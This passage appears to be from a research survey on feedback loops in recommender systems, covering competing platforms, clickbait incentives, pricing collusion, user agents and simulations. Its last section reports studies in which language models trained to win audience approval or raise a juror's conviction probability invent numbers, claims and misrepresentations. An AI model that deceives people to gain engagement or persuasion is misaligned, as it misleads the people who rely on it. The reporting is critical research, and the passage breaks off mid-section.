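*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes users, recommender and creators as a coupled system with several positive feedback loops, and notes that engineers do not traditionally design recommenders that way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* raises the same concern about a world with many AI agents. The risks it lists include destabilising dynamics, in which agents that adapt to one another create dangerous feedback loops, and selection pressures, in which competition and repeated deployment favour undesirable behaviour. It also says that most of the dynamics on its list have not yet emerged.

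The two risks can combine. Suppose A's engineers test a button for importing clips from B and keep it because it increases engagement on A. The button also raises one of the cross-effects. Testing it on a small share of A's users barely changes B's ranker, so the engineers cannot see what will happen once everyone has the button and B responds. After a few such changes on each platform, the cross-effect could pass 0.4 without anyone intending it.

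### Platforms that compete for users

Competition should protect users, since people can leave a platform that serves them badly. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022) studied when it does in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*. In their model, two platforms each choose a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options, observes the reward and learns which option is best. Users then choose a platform and stay on it. Users want as much reward as possible over time, and each platform wants as many users as possible.

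Jagadeesan and her co-authors look for Nash equilibria, situations in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Companies' choices can settle at an equilibrium, but its existence does not mean that real companies will reach it.

Let $R(n)$ be the most that any available algorithm can give each user when $n$ users supply it with data. With a single user, competition gives that user the best possible result, $R(1)$. With $N$ users the best possible result is $R(N)$, but if platforms do not share data, every level of service between $R(1)$ and $R(N)$ occurs in some equilibrium.

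The low end is possible because a platform's data can make up for a poor algorithm. Suppose there are a thousand users, with $R(1000) = 10$ and $R(1) = 6$, and all of them are on a platform whose mediocre algorithm gives each user 7. A rival with the best algorithm could give them 10 if they all moved, but a user who moves alone gets at most 6, so nobody moves. A new platform cannot enter this market however good its algorithm is, and the old one keeps its users as long as it gives each of them more than 6.

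Policy reports have proposed that platforms share data. Sharing removes the incumbent's advantage but can reduce exploration. When one option has a known reward and another might be better or worse, someone has to try the uncertain option before anyone can learn from it. If data are shared, each user would prefer that others try it, and platforms that compete for users respond by exploring less. For some versions of this problem, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that users get less than $R(N)$ in every symmetric equilibrium, where both platforms use the same algorithm, though never less than $R(1)$.

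The platforms in this model observe how much users benefit, so the failure is not caused by clicks being a poor proxy for benefit. It depends on users all wanting the same thing, being able to predict what each algorithm will give them, and never switching later. Many people use several platforms at once, which probably weakens the incumbent's hold on users. The result on exploration is the more worrying of the two for feeds, because Jiang and colleagues found that exploration slows the narrowing of a user's interests. If competition reduces exploration, it may speed up that narrowing, although users' interests are fixed in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model.

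Competing systems can diverge when their users have different needs. In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021) simulated several prediction programs that each start with a small random sample of data. At each step, every program makes a prediction for a new user, who then picks one program. Only that program gets the user's data. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how well informed the choice is. A user is $e^{\alpha}$ times as likely to pick a program that is right as one that is wrong. At $\alpha = 0$ users choose at random, and at $\alpha = 2$ they are about seven times as likely to pick a correct program as a wrong one.

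The programs stayed about equally good at everything when users chose blindly. When users were well informed, small chance differences in the starting data grew, because a program that was slightly better for one group attracted that group, learned more about it and improved for it again. The programs came to specialise in this way although nobody had designed them to divide the market. With four programs and a dataset of hand gestures, one specialised in fists and another in the "stop" gesture, and both did badly outside their speciality. In a dataset about people's incomes, one of eight programs specialised in men and another in women.

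This is partly good for users, who can pick the specialist that suits them. But the programs become less accurate for the population as a whole, which is a problem for a company that wants to attract new kinds of user. In one set of runs on the gesture data, users got the most accurate predictions with 16 competing programs, because fewer gave them too little choice and more left each program with too little data. Accuracy fell beyond 16 because the total amount of data was fixed, so the decline would matter less in a growing market.

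Ginart and colleagues expect an audience to split between platforms, while Jagadeesan and colleagues allow it to get stuck on one. They differ because the users in Ginart's model have varied needs and choose afresh each time. A search for restaurants may be closer to Ginart's model, and a social network where people have years of contacts may be closer to Jagadeesan's.

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) reports a more hopeful result. In its toy society, people either cooperate with their contacts or cheat them, and anyone whose contact cheats may ask for a new one. Engagement is the number of contacts replaced, so a recommender gets the most engagement by always suggesting people who cheat. Competition among recommenders generally left the society better off than either engagement-maximising recommenders or no recommendations at all. The model is far from any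 real platform, but people in it can punish a bad recommender by using another.

Competition may also restrain a platform that wants to change people's opinions. *Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) studies a recommender that tries to increase support for option 1. Sometimes the best way to do this is to show people option 2. Suppose option 1's supporters like option 1 with probability 0.6 and option 2 with probability 0.2. Showing them option 1 strengthens support for it 60% of the time, while showing them option 2 does so 80% of the time, because they usually dislike it. A monopolist can annoy its users in this way without losing them. In a preliminary extension, two recommenders with opposing aims face a trade-off between shaping opinion and staying popular.

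### Creators who divide their effort

In these models of competing platforms, the items do not change in response to the ranking. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, make them respond. Each creator in their game chooses how much quality to put into an item and how many tricks, such as a sensational headline or an angry tone. Quality is good for users and tricks are bad for them, but both raise engagement, and tricks are cheaper. In the simplest version, with $q$ for quality and $s$ for tricks,

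$$\text{engagement} = q + s, \qquad \text{cost} = q + \gamma s, \qquad \text{user's benefit} = q - \frac{s}{\tau} + \alpha .$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the effort tricks take relative to quality, $\tau$ is the user's tolerance of tricks, and $\alpha$ is the value of an item made with no effort. Users refuse items with a benefit below zero, so the platform shows the item with the highest engagement among the rest.

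A creator wants to use as many tricks as possible, because they are the easier way to win, but has to add just enough quality to keep the user from leaving. In equilibrium, items with more tricks therefore also have more quality, so the best-made items have the most sensational headlines.

The effect on quality of making tricks more expensive is stranger. Take two creators competing for one place that is worth 1 to them, with $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$. Neither will spend more than 1, and neither can settle on a fixed amount, because the other would spend slightly more. In equilibrium each spends a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the higher spender wins. The winner spends 2/3 on average. With these values the user tolerates one unit of tricks per unit of quality, so the winner buys equal amounts of both, $\tfrac{2}{3}/(1+\gamma)$ of each:

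| Ranking | Cost of tricks $\gamma$ | Average quality shown | Average tricks shown | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| By quality | any above 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The prize determines how much creators spend in total, so when tricks cost more, less is left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing a platform's ranking formula, which makes it easier to game, may therefore raise average quality. By that reasoning, X's release of its weights in August 2026 could have improved the posts people see. The last column is a reason for caution. Quality in the model means effort that helps users, before subtracting the harm from tricks, and in this case the extra tricks exactly cancel the benefit of the extra quality.

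Ranking by engagement can be worse for users than showing items at random. Suppose an item made without effort gives the user a benefit of 0.5. If the platform picks at random, creators gain nothing from effort, so they make basic items and the user gets 0.5 each time. If it ranks by engagement and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the two creators compete by using tricks, and the user's average benefit falls to about 0.01. Ranking by engagement can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Immorlica and colleagues found such cases when users' tolerance of tricks varied widely and tricks took no effort. This is possible because ranking by engagement maximises engagement for a given set of items, but creators respond to the ranking by making different items.

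They looked for the link between tricks and quality in data from Twitter, where 1,730 people had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They used readers' ratings of how angry the author seemed as a measure of tricks, and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The rank correlation between the two, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets, it was 0.05 in the personalised feed and close to zero in the chronological one.

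These correlations are weak, and likes are a poor measure of quality in a study of engagement. If anger itself attracts likes, angry tweets will get more of them even when nobody has put in any extra work. The theory also assumes that users can judge both quality and tricks before they consume an item, but often they cannot, which is why clickbait works. When users find out only afterwards, a creator has much less reason to improve the content behind a misleading headline, unless disappointed users leave the platform.

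### Sellers whose prices respond to the ranking

Online sellers' pricing programs can change prices faster than creators can change their videos. Economists worry about algorithmic collusion, in which these programs keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to do so. Each program is designed only to maximise revenue, but it can learn by trial and error that rivals respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, and that keeping its price high earns more.

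A shop's recommender affects what sellers' programs learn, because it decides which products shoppers see. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (Xu, Lee and Tan, 2023) simulated both kinds of algorithm together. The sellers' programs used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. Simulated shoppers saw a ranked list and spent effort examining each product, with tastes and search costs estimated from real data. The recommender chose products to maximise either the platform's revenue or the shoppers' benefit, and a random display was the baseline.

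The recommender that maximised revenue worsened collusion and raised prices, while the one that maximised shoppers' benefit led to lower, competitive prices. When Xu and his co-authors combined the two aims, prices moved steadily with the weight given to each. A plausible illustration is a seller's program that tries a small price cut on a kettle. If the ranking favours good value, the kettle appears on more screens, sales jump, and the program learns that cutting prices pays. If the ranking favours revenue, the cheaper kettle may appear on no extra screens, and the program learns to leave the price alone.

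Showing shoppers more products can hurt them, even when the recommender is designed to help them. If a page has room for only a few kettles, a seller who raises the price risks losing a place on the page. If the page shows nearly all of them, the expensive kettle stays visible and still sells to people who like its colour. A longer list therefore helps shoppers find what they want but puts less pressure on sellers to keep prices low. Xu and colleagues found no such harm when products were nearly alike, but the harm grew as products became more different.

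The finding gives regulators reason to investigate recommenders as well as pricing software, since an investigation of the pricing software alone would miss a recommender that rewards high prices. However, the finding rests on fairly simple learning programs and on a recommender that can calculate what benefits shoppers, which a real shop would have to infer from clicks, purchases and returns. The programs also behave quite differently from the two Amazon booksellers' fixed rules. A program that learns from its revenue would soon lower the price of a million-dollar textbook because nobody would buy it.

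### User agents that compare platforms

A user agent could give people the benefits of competition without the trouble of shopping around by asking several platforms for their best offers and choosing among them. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines when this leaves people better off than staying with one platform. In its model, the agent makes the final choice, whereas in the similar market in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026), the agent draws up a shortlist and the person makes the final purchase.

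Each platform offers an item whose true value to the user, $r$, lies between 0 and 1. The platform cannot change the item but can exaggerate in describing it. It picks an intensity $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and reports

$$A = r + \lambda\,(1 - r).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the report is honest, and at $\lambda = 1$ every item appears perfect. The agent tends to choose the item with the highest score, with some randomness, and sees the true value of only the item it chose. Platforms gain when the agent chooses them, and they gain more when the chosen item has a higher value.

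If the agent takes reports at face value, it is an equilibrium for every platform to report 1, because a platform that reported anything lower would only reduce its own chance of selection. The reports then carry no information and the agent chooses at random. Suppose three shops offer toasters worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to someone, and all three describe theirs as perfect. The agent's random choice is worth 0.6 on average, so a person who had always used the best shop loses a third of the value by getting an agent. Zheng and his co-authors do not show that platforms would end up in this equilibrium, or that it is the only one.

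Their remedy is a credibility correction. The agent keeps a number $\omega$ for each platform, starting at zero, and subtracts it from that platform's reports. After each purchase it updates the number for the platform it bought from:

$$\omega_{\text{new}} = \omega + \eta\,(A - r - \omega),$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast it learns. Take a shop that always reports 1 and always delivers 0.6, with $\eta = 0.2$. Its corrected score is 0.92 after one purchase, 0.73 after five and 0.64 after ten, so it approaches the true value. The shop never becomes honest, and the agent can still compare it fairly with others.

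Zheng and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well users do relative to their original platform. Start with the gain that accurate descriptions would bring, then subtract two costs:

- Learning has a cost proportional to the number of platforms divided by the number of choices each user makes.
- Changes in exaggeration have a cost proportional to how widely the gap between report and value varies for any one platform.

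Constant exaggeration, however large, adds nothing to the second cost, but changes in exaggeration add a lot. At the settings used in most of the experiments, with 16 platforms and 4,096 choices, the learning cost is at most about 0.05, but the second cost is 0.25 if the gap varies by as little as 0.05. A platform that was honest for a while and then began to exaggerate would do far more damage than one that had always exaggerated.

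The first choices are the riskiest. Suppose ten platforms all report a value of 1, but the user's original platform is worth 0.5, one new platform is worth 1, and the other eight are worth nothing. Over the first five choices, the user's average benefit is at most 0.3, compared with 0.5 from staying on the original platform. A tighter bound in the appendix lowers this maximum to about 0.22. The agent learns that a platform is worthless when it chooses it, but the untried platforms still appear to be worth 1. Even after the agent finds the platform that is worth 1, it cannot distinguish that platform from the untried ones.

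This loss depends partly on the agent's poor selection rule. A sensible agent would stay with the perfect platform after finding it, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that another rule could avoid the problem. They also prescribed the platforms' reports in this case, so it is not an equilibrium. More generally, each new platform needs testing, and each user can supply only a limited number of tests. Extra users do not help, because every agent keeps its own records. Pooling records might help if users' tastes were similar enough and platforms could not fake the feedback.

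In a simulated market, 16 platforms adjusted how much they exaggerated according to what benefited them. Users with uncorrected agents ended up 0.039 worse off on average than if they had stayed on their original platform. The correction turned this into an average gain of 0.048, although about a third of users still lost. The average was still negative after 64 choices. An agent that picks ten articles a day makes that many choices within a week, but one that picks household appliances would take far longer.

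For a second market, Zheng and colleagues grouped 2,048 products from Amazon data on musical instruments into virtual platforms. They measured an item's value by how closely its description matched a query based on the user's past purchases. The correction helped here, but the average benefit was still 0.008 below the original platform's (the interval, −0.016 to 0.0004, just includes zero), and about two thirds of users were worse off. Exaggeration explained little of this shortfall. The best offer on any platform was on average only 0.039 better than the original platform's, and randomness in the agent's choices reduced the benefit by 0.046, so users would have been slightly worse off even if every platform had been honest. When the agent chose less randomly, the average difference became positive, but the interval again included zero.

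The sign also depends on how one measures value. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the matching score with a prediction of the user's star rating, the same agents scored 0.009 higher than the original platform, with an interval entirely above zero. Neither measure is well supported, because the matching score had little or no positive relation to the ratings people had given, and the rating model predicted held-out ratings no better than a much simpler one. In the theory, the agent learns the exact value of everything it buys. A real agent would have to infer that value from ratings, returns or complaints, so it would be in much the same position as a platform that ranks by clicks.

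## Simulations of recommendation over time

Equations simple enough to solve on paper leave out much of what real recommenders do, such as retraining every month on data that their own rankings helped to produce. Simulations put some of that back. A typical one runs as follows:

1. The researchers create artificial users, with tastes that they invent or fit to real records.
2. A recommender, trained on the data so far, shows each user some items.
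3. Each user chooses, usually with some randomness.
4. The program adds the choices to the data and retrains the recommender.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times. The researchers then rerun everything with different random numbers to see which results were luck.

In a simulation, researchers can rerun the same period with a different ranker and see what simulated users would have chosen from items they were never shown, neither of which is possible on a live platform. They can also switch recommendations off, or give each ranker its own copy of the simulated world. Separate copies avoid a problem with live experiments described in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 articles. In a live experiment, a new ranking also affects people in the control group, through the choices of people who have it.

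As with the equations, the results depend on the assumptions and cannot show how large an effect is on a real platform, but researchers can change one assumption at a time to see which ones matter. Pappalardo and colleagues add that simulations are poor at revealing unexpected effects.

### Choices that converge while tastes stay fixed

Much of the later work builds on a simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018). The simulation has 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items arrive and each user consumes one item they have not had before. Users choose the item whose value to them is highest after it is multiplied by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is the item's place in the recommender's list. An item worth 0.5 in first place therefore beats one worth 0.8 in second, because $0.8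 \times 2^{-0.8}$ is 0.46. Users already know roughly 98% of each item's value to them, so the recommender gives them little new information and influences them mainly through position.

Chaney and her co-authors compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one based on users' true tastes. For pairs of similar users, they measured overlap by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. They used the overlap under the ideal recommender as the benchmark, because people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices.

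When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. When they retrained at every step, the excess similarity kept growing, and users did not get correspondingly more value from their choices. The recommender cannot distinguish items users chose for their value from items they chose because they were at the top, so it treats both kinds of choice as evidence of users' tastes.

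The users who fell furthest short of what ideal recommendations would have given them tended to be those who most resembled their nearest neighbour. This is probably because these recommenders represent unusual tastes poorly and steer people who have them towards what others like. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the training data to correct for the recommender's influence could make users better off and less alike.

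### Popularity that depends on early luck

Retraining can also make an item's success arbitrary. *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (Burghardt and Lerman, 2021) simulates 4,000 users and 200 items. At each step the recommender offers every user one item they have not seen, and the user takes it or refuses it with a probability hidden from the recommender. The recommender starts with data on 0.1% of user-item pairs, an average of four observations per item. Even an item that a quarter of users would take has a 32% chance of being refused four times in a row. A greedy recommender, which always offers the item it predicts will do best, then tends to pass over that item.

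Halfway through the simulation, the same item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in another. This variation increased as users took more items for reasons unrelated to their tastes.

Burghardt and Lerman tested a remedy called $\epsilon$-greedy, in which the recommender offers a random unseen item with probability $\epsilon$ and its best guess otherwise. Its prediction error was a small fraction of the greedy recommender's, items' popularity followed their true appeal much more closely, and results were more consistent across runs. Users also took more items at any given point than with greedy or purely random offers, although this gain was very slight in a version where the influence of chance differed for each user-item pair.

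This seems to conflict with the finding by Jiang and colleagues that a little noise speeds up the narrowing of interests. Their ranker already had full information about what users liked, so random recommendations added no information and only gave new interests a chance to grow. Burghardt and Lerman's recommender starts with no information about its users, whose tastes never change. A real platform presumably has both incomplete information and changing tastes to some degree, so the best amount of exploration is hard to work out in advance.

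Every user in the simulation eventually sees all 200 items, which corrects early mistakes. On a platform with millions of items, most never get a second chance, so early luck may matter more. Recommending items at random is also risky there because some are bad or harmful. Burghardt and Lerman suggest drawing the random items from a vetted pool.

### Whether each person's consumption broadens or narrows

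Recommendations might lead each person to a wider range of things while leading everybody to the same things, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Two papers from the same group appear to disagree about whether each person's range widens.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, built a simulated shop from purchase histories volunteered by more than 5,000 US Amazon customers. They kept 2,191 people who bought something every month, with about a million purchases in 1,561 product categories. Each "item" in the simulation is a category, such as vitamins. After six months of real data, the program simulated two years. Each day, the same people bought the same number of items as they had in the real data, but the program selected the items.

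Barlacchi and colleagues tested seven recommenders, retrained monthly, at six adoption rates from 0 to 1. The adoption rate is the probability that a shopper picks from the recommender's list of twenty items. Otherwise the shopper picks from a set of generally popular items (40%), their own past purchases (40%) and items they have never bought (20%).

Diversity was measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread equally over items and approaches 1 when one item takes nearly all of them. As adoption rose from 0 to 1, the average coefficient for individual shoppers at the end of the two years fell by 11% to 35%, so on average they spread their purchases more evenly. For the shop as a whole, diversity fell with most recommenders, by up to 28%. The largest fall came from LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the twenty most popular items and more than doubled the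 similarity between shoppers. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender, made shoppers up to 33% less alike.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, then ran eight recommenders on data from 1,021 Amazon customers and from 366 users of the music service Last.fm, who had listened to 9,254 artists. Individual consumption at the end of the two years was again more even where adoption was higher, mildly on Amazon and strongly on Last.fm. But when the researchers tracked each simulation monthly, individual consumption became less even over time at every adoption rate, and they call the earlier gain illusory.

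An invented example shows how both results can hold. The numbers are Gini coefficients for a typical shopper:

| Adoption rate | Month 1 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper compares the two numbers in the last column and finds that recommendations help. The 2026 paper also compares the numbers in each row and finds that diversity declines.

Measuring the effect of recommendations requires comparing people who follow them with people who don't at the same date. That comparison still favours recommendations, so "illusory" is too strong a word. The adoption rates in the 2026 paper include zero, so consumption evidently narrows even when nobody follows a recommendation. The simulated shoppers' own habits could cause this narrowing, because two fifths of what they consider without recommendations comes from their past purchases.

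A bigger worry is that the measure covers only items a person has bought at least once. Someone who has bought coffee ten times and bread ten times scores 0, which is perfect diversity. If they then buy their first lamp, the score rises to 0.29, as if their shopping had narrowed. Someone who buys only coffee also scores 0. A fall in the coefficient can therefore mean that people spread their attention more evenly over familiar things, as Barlacchi and colleagues found for one recommender on Last.fm.

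The papers agree much more about concentration on a few items. In the Amazon data, concentration rose with adoption for most recommenders, and in the 2026 paper it also rose over time. With SpectralCF, one of these recommenders, the concentration coefficient for the whole shop rose from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 when shoppers followed only its recommendations. Raising its adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. The Last.fm data changed much less, and the most popular artists there gained almost no new listeners.

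In both datasets, the growth in concentration slowed over the two years, as it would if the loop gain fell while popular items filled the market. This is milder than the unlimited growth in some of the analytic models. Barlacchi and colleagues also cite a field experiment at an online retailer in which diversity also rose for individuals but fell overall. Their simulated shoppers ignore prices and brands, so the percentages are unlikely to hold in a real shop.

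### Social networks populated by language models

A formula is enough to simulate shoppers who pick items from a list. Users of a social network also write posts and decide whom to follow, and researchers now use language models to simulate them. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 500 users, each with a profile drawn from a survey of American voters. Over 10,000 steps, randomly selected users wrote posts about news stories, reposted each other's posts and followed one another.

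The simulated network soon developed the inequality and political division that Twitter's harshest critics describe. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90% of reposts. Users overwhelmingly followed others in their own political camp. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, and in one of the five runs it was 0.01.

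Larooij and Törnberg's simulation used a simple form of engagement-based ranking. Half of the ten posts in each timeline came from accounts the user did not follow, and the program selected those posts for their high numbers of reposts. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization".

One of the six interventions selected posts from strangers by recency instead of engagement. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. Even if followers and reposts were distributed at random, the coefficients would be about 0.21 and 0.50, because the averages are low (6.9 followers per user and 1.1 reposts per post). Removing engagement-based selection therefore eliminated roughly half of the inequality beyond chance. The rest still supports a weaker version of the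 paper's claim, in which reposts show an account to new people, some of them follow it, and its later posts start with a larger audience.

The other interventions had smaller effects on the most successful accounts and posts:

| Change to the network | Followers of the top account | Reposts of the top post | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | |
| Newest posts from strangers | 56 | 57 | Partisan users gain influence |
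| Fewer widely reposted posts | 132 | 121 | Political division unchanged |
| More posts from the other side | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 | Partisan users lose influence |
| Hidden follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | More follows and reposts |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change |

Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts also made follows across party lines somewhat more common. The average moved from −0.84 to −0.74 on a scale where −1 means that nobody follows the other side. One of the five runs of the unmodified network also ended at −0.74, so the improvement is modest compared with the variation between runs. Larooij and Törnberg made every intervention more extreme than a company plausibly would, and treat the effects as upper limits.

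### Language models as stand-ins for people

All of this assumes that a language model reacts to a feed roughly as a person would. That assumption matters less for networks whose real users are AI agents. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents at least respond in the directions that theories of human behaviour predict. The study modelled 558 agents on real users of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, and varied how many posts each agent saw at a time.

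With 33 posts on the screen instead of 7, the odds that an agent would like, repost or quote a given post fell by 73%. People have limited attention, so they should also react to a smaller share of posts when they see more, but the drop is weak evidence that the agents have anything like human attention. An agent that always reacted to the same number of posts would show a similar drop, because the share it reacted to would fall by 79% (1 − 7/33).

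Popularity also had the predicted effect. In the baseline condition, a one-unit increase in the logarithm of a post's past engagement multiplied the odds of a reaction by about 100. Peng and colleagues let popularity develop by itself instead of assigning it at random, so part of this association may arise because the agents like the same posts for the same reasons. They also had no matching human data, so they cannot say whether people would respond as strongly.

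The agents were very sensitive to the wording of their instructions. When the prompt described reposting as the usual reaction, reposts rose from under 2% of reactions to between 62% and 83%. When the prompt mentioned no norm, the agents mostly reacted by liking posts, so they have a default behaviour even without a hint. Peng and colleagues recommend testing several versions of the instructions before trusting a result.

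Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, compared some of their results with human data. They showed feeds of 40 real tweets to 13,835 agents and tried to get them to engage with reliable news. Agents with an unmodified feed reacted to news 0.03 times per feed on average. This rose to 0.23 with two added news posts and 0.36 with four. It was 0.35 when two added posts appeared to come from celebrities, and 1.62 when two were placed at or near the top of the feed.

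Li and colleagues compared the effect of the added posts with the results of a field experiment by Yu and colleagues that steered YouTube's recommendations towards news. In that experiment, each extra percentage point of news in people's recommendations raised the share of news in what they watched by 1.36 points. In the simulation, each extra point of news in the feed raised its share of the agents' reactions by 1.33 points with two added posts and 1.11 with four. The agreement is encouraging, although the simulation measured agents' likes and reposts on simulated Twitter, while the experiment measured what people watched on YouTube.

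The largest simulated effect, that of top placement, has no such check and is also the most suspect. The agent receives all 40 tweets as one long text, and language models are known to treat different parts of a long text unequally. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it. In the unmodified feeds, 70% of the agent's reactions went to the first three posts. A team that used the simulation to choose an intervention would pick top placement, partly because of how the model processes long text.

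The feeds in this simulation also did not adapt to what the agents had clicked, so the match with YouTube covers only a reaction to extra news. Larooij and Törnberg's results, by contrast, depend on thousands of rounds of following and reposting, in which small errors in each reaction could add up. Li and colleagues propose a harder test, in which researchers record the simulation's predictions before running the experiment on people.

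## Experiments with language models that compete for attention

A company that wants more likes can also have a language model draft posts, show them to simulated readers, and train the model on the posts they prefer. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used this method to test whether a model that learns to win an audience also becomes less truthful.

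### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a short election speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post about a news article. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou always instructed the model to stay faithful to the source.

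GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote some thoughts about them and chose one to buy, vote for or like.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages from the same source and learns to imitate the one that most characters chose. In text feedback, the model does this and also learns to predict the comments each character wrote. Unlike votes, these comments can show which part of a message worked.

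El and Zou measured success by setting each trained model against its original version, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. They measured harm by having GPT-4o check every message for misrepresentation, populist language, encouragement of unsafe behaviour and "disinformation", by which they meant any number or statistic not in the source.

The best-known result comes from Qwen with text feedback on social media. It won 57.5% of its contests, which the paper reports as 7.5% more engagement, and produced 188.6% more disinformation. The base rate was low, so this was a rise from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. The full results, as percentages of messages, are:

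| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
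| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. These pairs combine figures from different runs. The 6.3% gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 4.9% gain also came from Llama, but the disinformation and populism figures came from Qwen, which gained 2.4% in votes.

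Harm did not always increase with success. After training, Llama was more popular on social media but invented fewer numbers. Even after training, Qwen invented fewer numbers than the original Llama. In sales, rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's misleading pitches from about 9 to 15 in 1,024 but raised its win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

El and Zou repeated all the experiments with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models gained about as much popularity as before, or more, but harm fell in 7 of the 20 combinations of model, method and type of harm, compared with 2 of 20 for the first audience. The increases in misrepresentation and populism are more robust findings because they occurred in every combination with both audiences.

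Invented numbers cannot explain most of Qwen's success on social media. Even if every post that contained one had won its contest, those posts would have added only about 2.4 points to the win rate, which rose by 7.5 points. The invented numbers look more like a by-product of whatever else the audience liked, perhaps a livelier and more specific style.

### People, scoring and larger models

GPT-4o-mini playing Dorothy may not judge a sales pitch as a real customer would, so El and Zou showed 49 pairs of Llama's pitches to 38 people. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 answers (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% in simulation. This is good evidence that the gain in appeal carries over to people. We can learn little about deception from this test, because at a rate of 2.6% only one or two of the trained model's 49 pitches would have been misleading. El and Zou note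 that real users have outside knowledge and can punish a false claim, which might reduce the harm.

The automated scoring is a weaker point. El and Zou compared it with human labels on 100 messages and found close agreement on everything except unsafe encouragement. But the sample had only ten harmless messages for each type of harm, too few to detect a false-alarm rate of 2%, which could account for every flag on the original Qwen's social media posts. The definition of disinformation is also crude. It included a post that gave a death toll of 80 when the article said "at least 78", but not a false claim with no number in it.

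El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini as a writer, but for the sales and social media tasks only, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task. They report its win rates but not its rates of harm.

The closest follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), also uses small models but trains them more intensively. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, while a larger Qwen model played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), with the increase in that probability as the reward. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes fabrications easier to identify than in an open-ended sales pitch.

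With a stubborn juror who began at 10%, the average final probability rose from 59% to 96% for the smaller prosecutor and from 47% to 96% for the larger one. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The prosecutors also invented more claims when Wei and colleagues moved them to two other settings, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. The same model served as both juror and auditor, and persuading a single juror differs from competing for a place in a feed. Still, the increase is far larger than any El and Zou found.

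Wei and colleagues then tried to prevent it:

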